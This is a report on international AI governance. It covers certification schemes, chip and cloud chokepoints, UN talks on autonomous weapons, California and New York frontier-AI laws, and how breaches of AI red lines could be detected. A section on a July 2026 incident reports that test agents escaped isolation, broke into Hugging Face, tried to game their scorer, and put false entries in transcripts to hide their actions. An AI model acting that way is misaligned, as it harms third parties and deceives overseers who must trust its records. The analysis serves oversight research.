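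This builds on *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which called for an International AI Organization to certify "jurisdictions", meaning states and their regulators. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would have less reason to fear foreign inspectors stealing their secrets. A country without the necessary expertise could ask the organization to monitor companies for it. The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes laboratories working directly for an army or intelligence service.

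The 2023 proposal also addresses the problem that each state would rather let others bear the cost of punishing an offender. It suggests certifying a state only if that state's own law bans AI trade with uncertified countries. Suppose a member's AI trade is worth 50 a year with other members and 5 with an uncertified country. If the member could ignore the ban without penalty, it would gain 5 by doing so. If it would lose its certificate for ignoring the ban, it would give up 50 to keep 5. Trager and colleagues write that states would then have to act collectively to *avoid* enforcing the rules.

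Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose putting pressure on companies directly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, in which countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would combine their buying power. A company could sell in their markets only if it tested its models before release and accepted independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident-monitoring systems, and agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. They wouldn't need American or Chinese consent. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for an international AI agency, but endorsing a call is much easier than closing a market to a popular product.

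### Is there an equivalent of dollar clearing?

The FATF's lists hurt partly because so much international business is done in dollars. A bank in Manila that wants to send dollars to Cairo usually needs an account with a bank that can settle the payment in New York. It needs this service every day, has few substitutes for it, and can lose it overnight. AI has several possible chokepoints, but most of them lack at least one of these features.

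| What members could withhold | Who mainly controls it | How soon losing it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing, for comparison | Large banks under US regulation | Within days |
| Cloud computing | American companies | Within days, unless the user has its own chips |
| Access to leading models | American companies | Within days, unless a free model will do |
| Advanced chips | American designers and Taiwanese factories | Over several years, as old chips wear out or fall behind |
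| Machines for making chips | Dutch, American and Japanese companies | Over several years |

Cloud computing is the closest match, since the provider can switch it off. But a country keeps the chips it has already bought, so if it had a large data centre when members cut it off, it could continue a forbidden training run there. Some chips also get past export controls. China has been unable to buy the best American chips legally for years, and ChinaTalk describes it as short of chips, but also lists smuggling among the ways Chinese companies still benefit from American technology.

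Some people doubt that controlling computing power can support this kind of governance. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, argues that AI has no central point of control like the internet's master directory of names and addresses, which the US government oversaw for three decades. Chip controls can limit who builds the most advanced models, but they do much less once developers publish capable models and engineers learn to run them on less hardware. This objection is strong for red lines on uses such as social scoring or sexual deepfakes, which need no advanced chips, but weaker for red lines on the most powerful new systems, which still take an enormous number of chips to train. Even for those systems, freely available older models may eventually be able to do what the red lines forbid.

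The sellers' incentives also differ. If a listing adds $3 million a year to a bank's costs in a small country where it earns $2 million, the bank will leave without being told to. But it will stay in a large country where it earns $2 billion, even if the extra checks cost $300 million. Market enforcement therefore works best against countries where the enforcing companies earn little. A country that wants to train the most advanced AI is likely to be one of a chip company's best customers, and the company will keep selling to it unless a government forbids the sale.

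### Can it bite on the United States and China?

The largest customers and suppliers are in the two countries whose AI companies most need restraining. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese ones about 10%, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. If the standards body listed the United States, the other members could put little pressure on it by withholding cloud services, because they buy most of those services from American companies.

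The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together use their leverage in chip production to slow American AI badly, but they rely heavily on the United States for their security, and Dutch chip machines contain American technology. So far Washington has used this dependence to make the Netherlands restrict sales to China. Requiring members to enforce the rules doesn't solve the problem either. If the uncertified country were the United States, the trade at stake for a member might be worth 60 a year instead of 5, and the member would do better to give up its certificate and the 50 that came with it. If enough members were in that position, the arrangement would end.

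LaForge and Orr's plan avoids part of this difficulty because it puts a condition on sales, and American companies want to sell abroad. A company might still delay releasing its best models in those markets, as some have done in Europe, and leave the governments to explain the delay to their voters. A condition on sales also covers only what a company wants to sell. It would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise.

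Many of these governments have lost interest in strict rules. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that officials in the EU and other Western countries have turned away from new regulation and towards using AI to revive slow economies. The Trump administration is promoting exports of American AI and offering new financing to countries that buy it. These governments would be asking their own companies to give up American technology just as the US makes it easier to buy.

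Penalties are harder to use against China because much of the penalty is already in place. A country can leave the FATF's grey list by fixing its laws, which gives it a reason to fix them. But the United States restricts chip exports to China mainly to stay ahead of it, and would probably continue even if Chinese safety law became the best in the world. China would therefore gain little from meeting the standard. To give China a reason to comply, the United States would have to offer to sell it chips in return, which many Americans would see as helping a rival.

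In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls and access to American models out of the safety talks. They want experts from both countries to exchange testing methods without being drawn into wider disputes. That would make the talks easier to hold, but the experts would have nothing to offer or withhold if one side ignored a shared standard.

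China has also started its own club. According to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, in July 2026 it announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries to help developing countries build and use AI. A country that Trager's body had listed could look there for models and investment. Countries on the FATF's lists have no such alternative, because every major financial centre belongs to the FATF.

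Trager nevertheless thinks Beijing and Washington are likely to join, especially if their trading partners do. Trump's attack in Shenzhen on "globalist regulation" makes this look optimistic for now, but the FATF's origins suggest how Washington's position could change. After the United States regulated its own banks, it wanted international rules so that foreign competitors couldn't undercut them. If Congress imposed strict safety duties on American AI developers, they would have a similar reason to want the same duties abroad. The White House accord of September is voluntary, so developers have little reason to ask for this yet.

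A standards body might have more success with the countries in between. Suppose the United States and the EU both restricted dangerous training runs, and a developer moved its work to a small country that had chips but no rules. That country would depend on other countries for new chips, maintenance and most of its customers. Members could threaten to cut these off and would lose little by doing so.

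## Do non-binding norms turn into binding law?

The FATF's recommendations are still not binding, but more than 100 countries now have strong national laws against terrorist financing that follow them. People who favour soft law on AI often hope it will lead to binding law in a similar way. They see a declaration or code as a first step that lets governments try out wording and find allies before they commit. A common example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 and much of which it put into two binding treaties in 1966.

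Sceptics see soft law as a substitute for binding law. A government that doesn't want a treaty can back a declaration, or another round of talks, and tell critics that it is dealing with the problem. Governments adopted the UN's declaration on cloning after giving up on a treaty, and more than twenty years later it is still only a declaration.

These claims lead to different predictions. If soft law is a first step toward binding law, the wording should become more exact over time and opposition should shrink. If it is a substitute, opponents should accept years of talks and resist most when someone proposes making the text binding. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted long enough to test both predictions.

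### Thirteen years of talks

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews. Some warships already carry anti-missile systems of this kind. As of August 2026, fully autonomous weapons were not known to have attacked people, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say armed drones able to strike on their own are already in use in some conflicts.

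Diplomacy on autonomous weapons began in 2013, when Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, warned about them. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the later talks to his report. Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's bans and limits are in separate protocols that each state can choose to join. The newest protocol dates from 2003.

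In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including one that holds humans responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that the CCW's review conference in December 2021 ended with an agreement only to keep talking. A conference report by the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) says that most states wanted new binding rules, but a few states that were developing the weapons were preventing any move towards them.

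In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The CCW's parties responded by telling a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, complained that this committed the CCW to low ambition for three years. The group was right about the timetable, but the drafting helped build support. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later,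 Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that supported negotiating binding rules.

### What the experts agreed

By the summer of 2026 the experts had a fairly detailed draft, whose main parts ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes. The draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if the user could not anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It called for human judgement and control, with specific measures to ensure them, and for testing in realistic conditions. How the weapon found and attacked targets had to be adequately predictable and reliable.

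Much of this restated existing law. Armies may not make indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so banning autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully adds little unless the ban specifies how to recognise them. The ICRC wanted two additions that would have drawn clearer lines. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence or that have people as their target profile. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that limit, a weapon might strike a civilian bus that no longer carried soldiers.

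Suppose an army programs a drone to attack anyone holding a rifle. The ICRC's first addition would forbid the drone outright, and an inspector could establish the breach from the drone's target profile. Under the experts' draft, the army could argue that it had anticipated and limited the drone's effects, and judging that argument would require details that only the army had.

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. States instead weakened it during the final week under pressure from the United States and Russia, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The final text no longer mentioned the weapons' design and development, or whether their operation was predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It kept the statement that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the laws of war.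 The experts adopted it by consensus on 4 September.

Türkiye joined this agreement but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to human control created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. It could join the consensus because the text had no legal force. This supports the claim that non-binding norms substitute for binding law, although the text also gave the treaty's supporters agreed wording to build on.

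### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted for it and nine abstained. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The vote shows very wide support for negotiating, but the quoted wording did not ask for a binding instrument, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for the resolution.

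The CCW's parties met for their next review conference in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 30 days spread over two years. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

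Over the next two days the supporters gave up most of what they had asked for. Løvold describes the changes in a second article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| When | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
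| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties adopted the last version, which leaves out prohibitions and restrictions. The experts have until 2028 to "elaborate" the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The 2021 conference had already told them to "elaborate" possible measures, so the progress since then is that the measures have become a single instrument with a deadline.

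The consensus rule explains most of this result. Any party can block a text by objecting, so a text passes only if every party prefers it to no text. Most parties would have accepted a treaty mandate, but they also preferred a weak mandate to none. The experts' previous mandate had ended with their report, and without a new one the work would have stopped. Russia could therefore keep objecting and wait for the others to lower their demands. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 parties would have been enough, and the 98 supporters would have won even if a dozen of them were observers without a vote.

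The rule also lets opponents control the timetable. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing the existing protocols at all. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes similar obstruction at earlier meetings, where states refused to confirm the rules of procedure and blocked observers from participating.

### Who wanted what

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. They have a point, because the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. But these general rules let each army decide whether its own weapon is predictable enough. A specific ban would take away some of those decisions, which is presumably one reason both countries oppose one.

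Accounts differ on how responsible the United States was for the outcome. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates new law on such weapons, blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian, as relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise. Both accounts could be true. The United States has said that it prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, and it had no need to block the final text while Russia was doing so. During the week, its delegates pointed to Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI but would not accept a binding treaty.

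The remaining military powers were less united than the vote in New York suggests. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, and reports that China and Iran were open to a protocol. It also says European and NATO states generally supported a protocol or were open to one, so some of these governments may have been willing to accept a protocol even though they preferred a non-binding agreement.

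The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. It still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews, she said the path to one was "still open". It is open, but the experts' recommendation in 2028 will probably need consensus too, which would let Russia object again.

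### A ban that came in time

The CCW has produced a red line before. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, which forbids using laser weapons specifically designed to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision" or supplying them to anyone else.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system that could damage eyes. The United States had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that September and cancelled the weapon in October, the same month the CCW's parties adopted the protocol. No army is known to have made wide use of blinding lasers since.

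The protocol required states to give up little. Armies could keep the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident, because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind. It doesn't forbid developing or making such weapons. Soldiers already had other ways to disable an enemy, and no army's battle plans depended on blinding people. Any state could have vetoed the protocol under the same consensus rule, but none cared enough about the weapon to do so.

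Autonomous weapons are much more useful. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is harder to stop. A ban might have been easier in 2014, when the CCW's talks began and few armies had anything to give up. The number of armies with a reason to object has grown every year since.

### Leaving the consensus forum

A ban can also come after wide use, as it did with landmines. Armies had laid tens of millions of anti-personnel mines by the 1990s, and the mines went on killing civilians long after wars ended. When the CCW's parties reviewed their rules on mines in May 1996, they reached consensus only on new restrictions, such as requiring some mines to deactivate themselves.

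That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Willing states negotiated it outside the CCW. At the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew from the talks when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

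More than 160 states eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Exports nearly stopped, and the United States mostly followed the treaty's rules for years without joining. China and Russia never joined either, and Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

Members began to leave in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The five countries argued that Russia had no such restriction and that they might need mines to slow an invasion. The treaty allowed them to leave after six months' notice, as long as they weren't at war when the notice ran out. Ukraine is at war, so it couldn't leave this way. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for.

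These five countries kept to the landmine ban only as long as they saw little need for mines. Binding law still made leaving slower and more public, because parliaments had to debate it and governments had to give reasons. Most parties have stayed, but many of them face no threat of invasion.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route. They could also go to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote and which Anews describes as a possible forum. The Arms Trade Treaty is a good precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, and days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. Stop Killer Robots (2026) has pointed to another option within the CCW, a formal proposal under the convention's own articles.

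A treaty made this way would almost certainly lack Russia, the United States and Israel, but it could still discourage other armies from buying autonomous weapons and companies from making them. Mines, however, are cheap and simple, and states outside the mine ban treaty gained only a limited advantage over its members. If autonomous drones decide battles, an army without them could lose a war to one that has them, and members of the new treaty would feel pressure to leave much sooner than Finland and Poland did with the mine ban.

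### From company promises to state law

Non-binding norms on AI have become binding law faster within countries than between them, since a national legislature can outvote those who object. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. In September 2025 California made such a framework compulsory through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed with SB 315.

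The full duties in California and New York apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train a model. The table compares these duties with what companies had promised.

| What companies had promised | What California and New York require |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework | Companies must publish one and follow it |
| To set thresholds for severe risks | They must describe their thresholds, but they choose them |
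| To involve outside evaluators as appropriate | They must explain how they use outside evaluators |
| To share information about risks | They must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds | No equivalent general ban |

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report such dangers. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat offences. These fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of even the smallest company that qualifies.

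Legislators in both states had tried to include a prohibition. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban. The final laws in both states left out the ban but kept the duties to write, publish and report.

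A company can also change the framework it has to follow. California's law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allows such a change if the company publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its framework, but not for weakening it openly.

Large developers had few strong reasons to fight these duties, because they already had frameworks and a law would require rivals to publish them too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow rule, because it requires little more of the main companies than they were already doing. It requires more of a company that never published a framework or would like to abandon the one it has.

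### What separates the norms that hardened

Whether a non-binding norm becomes binding law seems to depend most on how much the law would burden those who can block it. The same forum, working under the same consensus rule, banned blinding lasers but not autonomous weapons, because the leading armies wanted autonomous weapons more. In California and New York, where governors had a veto but companies did not, the ban on dangerous releases was dropped while less burdensome duties passed.

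Supporters of a rule can sometimes get around a veto, as they did with landmines. This works best when the rule is useful even without the states that refuse it. A country that clears its own minefields protects its farmers whatever Russia does, but it gets much less protection from halting its training of dangerous AI models if the United States and China continue theirs.

Clear wording helps norms become binding law, but it doesn't by itself explain which ones do. The drafters of the laser protocol could describe a blinding weapon in one sentence. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is about as short, but states left it out. Majority support isn't enough in a consensus forum either. The number of governments backing negotiations on autonomous weapons rose for years without changing Russia's position.

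Both claims about soft law are therefore partly right, because governments with opposite aims can use the same text. The experts' elements gave the treaty's supporters agreed language that they could take to another forum. They also let opponents delay through three years of talks, followed by two more. Supporters can limit such delay by setting a date after which they will negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did in 1996, but the threat has to be believable. Guterres set a deadline of 2026 for autonomous weapons, but no group of states had committed to leaving the CCW if it passed.

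Among the proposed AI red lines, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks the most like the laser protocol, because the United States and China have already accepted the idea and neither is known to want such a system. A ban on building superintelligence looks more like the autonomous weapons talks, because the countries whose consent matters most would also have to give up the most.

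## Could a breach of an AI red line be detected?

A state that gave up building superintelligence would want good evidence that its rivals had stopped too. Governments could probably detect the largest training runs, because these need huge data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. They would struggle to detect a small training run, or a forbidden use of a model that already exists. When an AI system itself does something forbidden, outsiders usually find out only if it harms someone who notices.

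| Red line | Observable sign | Who can see it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Use:* reading workers' emotions | Contracts, software settings | The employer, its supplier, some staff | Systems that workers never hear about |
| *Use:* mass surveillance by a state | Patterns in requests to a model | The agency, and its AI supplier if the model runs in the supplier's cloud | Models on the agency's own chips |
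| *Use:* letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Orders, exercises, equipment | The armed forces, perhaps foreign spies | How the software would act in a crisis |
| *Behaviour:* hacking without permission | Break-ins, stolen passwords, logs | The victim, the developer | Who runs the system, and its reasoning |
| *Behaviour:* self-copying | An unapproved copy | The operator, the cloud provider | Copies on machines nobody monitors |
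| *Capability:* expert help with biological weapons | Test results | The developer, outside evaluators | Untested models, and abilities that tests miss |
| *Capability:* a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 145,000 chips and their heat | Chip makers, power companies, satellite operators | What the chips are computing |
| *Capability:* a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | About 290 chips | The operator | Often the whole site |

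### Banned uses

A banned use rarely needs much computing power. An employer can score workers' voices with a few chips, so nobody will find the system by looking for large data centres. The evidence is in contracts, emails and software settings, and in the accounts of people who built the system or were harmed by it.

A company that runs a model in its own cloud can screen requests and answers automatically, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using the same method to catch forbidden research. Screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips, because running a model takes relatively few of them. Users could also disguise what they were doing. Both problems apply to surveillance and social scoring too. A government that downloads a free model and runs it on its own chips avoids the screening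 altogether.

Inspectors could also test AI products that are on sale. But as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, this would miss private uses of AI, such as a disinformation operation. A dishonest operator might also recognise the test and make the system comply during it.

Outsiders therefore often learn of a banned use only if someone who knows about it reports it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret system has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then over 99% if 500 people know, but only about 10% if ten do. Real colleagues are less independent, because the same loyalty or fear can keep all of them quiet. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, ran for well over a decade before a defector described it. Baker and colleagues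 consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work.

Intelligence agencies can look for military uses of AI without the permission of the state they are watching. But a government that relies on a secret source may be unable to share its evidence, so other states have to take its word.

### Banned behaviours and the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how forbidden behaviour can be discovered, and how late that can happen. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet.

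OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through a shared software store, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had put the store out of service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline and closed some of the gaps, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

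Agents found another route to the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, because its own AI-based monitoring had connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it could not identify the model they used.

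OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own systems. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

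Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the breach and 23 days from OpenAI's alert of 27 June, and it came from two companies comparing their records. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI from the server name alone, but a developer that wanted to stay hidden would not have offered its files for comparison. A legal duty to report incidents might not have sped up attribution much, because a company can't report an incident until it recognises it.

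Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not why. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, and an employee told Fortune (2026) that the agents had only simulated the destructive commands they sent to the company's cloud systems. In the timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and that they thought Hugging Face might host the solutions. Outside investigators who read the agents' reasoning reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. This difference would matter for a red line on deception or power seeking, because a breach can depend on what the system was trying to do, and the developer usually has the best evidence of that.

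Those investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could establish which models took part, how roughly 1,200 agents had organised themselves, and that agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their task. To check how complete their evidence was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their evidence covered well over 95% of the relevant messaging.

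Agents had put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts while working out how to hide their actions. METR found only small-scale tests of this technique, but can't rule out that agents successfully altered other records.

OpenAI limited the investigation. It chose the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the intruders had got or whether similar incidents had happened before. The investigators could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. They had only about 285 transcripts on their early visits, and they revised their findings significantly after OpenAI gave them a much larger set. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. An inspector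 with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. It has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An outside evaluator who tested only released models would not have seen it.

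### Banned capabilities and the size of a training run

Outside observers cannot see a model's capabilities. Many proposals limit training compute instead, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

The number of chips needed for a run is easy to work out. In training, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time each chip completes

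4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing the size of the run by this figure gives the number of chips. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290. The next table adds two other limits from proposals collected by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, and assumes about one kilowatt of power per chip.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Can satellites find the site? |
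|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 145 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Probably |

Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW), all of which it must release as heat. It may cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have the large cooling towers it needs. A site with 1,000 chips needs only cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

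Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

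Power companies can detect a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. Most alarms based on power use would probably be false, so inspectors would need other evidence to identify the sites running AI.

A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four years, and the model would probably be out of date before training finished. The same chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

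Governments can also count chips where companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory those chips need. An agency could register each new chip at the factory and track it to its data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has traced only 15% of the total to specific data centres, partly because it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about seven simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 3,000 of 10²⁴.

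The draft superintelligence treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so enforcing it would require monitoring clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. A cluster that size would take about five years to complete a forbidden run, so smaller ones hardly matter. But many universities and ordinary companies own clusters at least that large, and inspectors would have to find them all.

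### What falling training costs do to a fixed limit

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁴ after six years. About 200 of today's chips could then train it in 100 days, and fewer would be needed if chips got faster.

If governments left the limit at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could by then build the dangerous system lawfully. If they lowered the limit to keep up, they would have to check far more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 chips.

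Baker and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. Monitoring could still give governments time to study the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could buy more time by restricting chip production or expensive research into better training methods. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts such research. The paper judges that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that new ways of developing AI could weaken it.

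### What happens inside a declared data centre

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to learn what it does, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. They need to check that the declared work took place, that it was allowed, that the chips did nothing else, and that the state has no hidden chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of breaches through each of three checks but only 20% through the fourth, their detection rate against such a state is about 20%.

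Inspectors can check declared training by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and code. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, rerun those parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match closely enough. They then add up the operations in all the declared work and compare the total with the number the chips could have performed, estimated from their power use.

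Accounting for computation resembles the IAEA's accounting for plutonium and has the same weakness. In 100 days, 145,000 chips can perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors can measure that total only to within 1%, the uncertainty of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is enough to hide five runs of 10²⁴ each. A small run can therefore go undetected even in a large data centre that inspectors know about.

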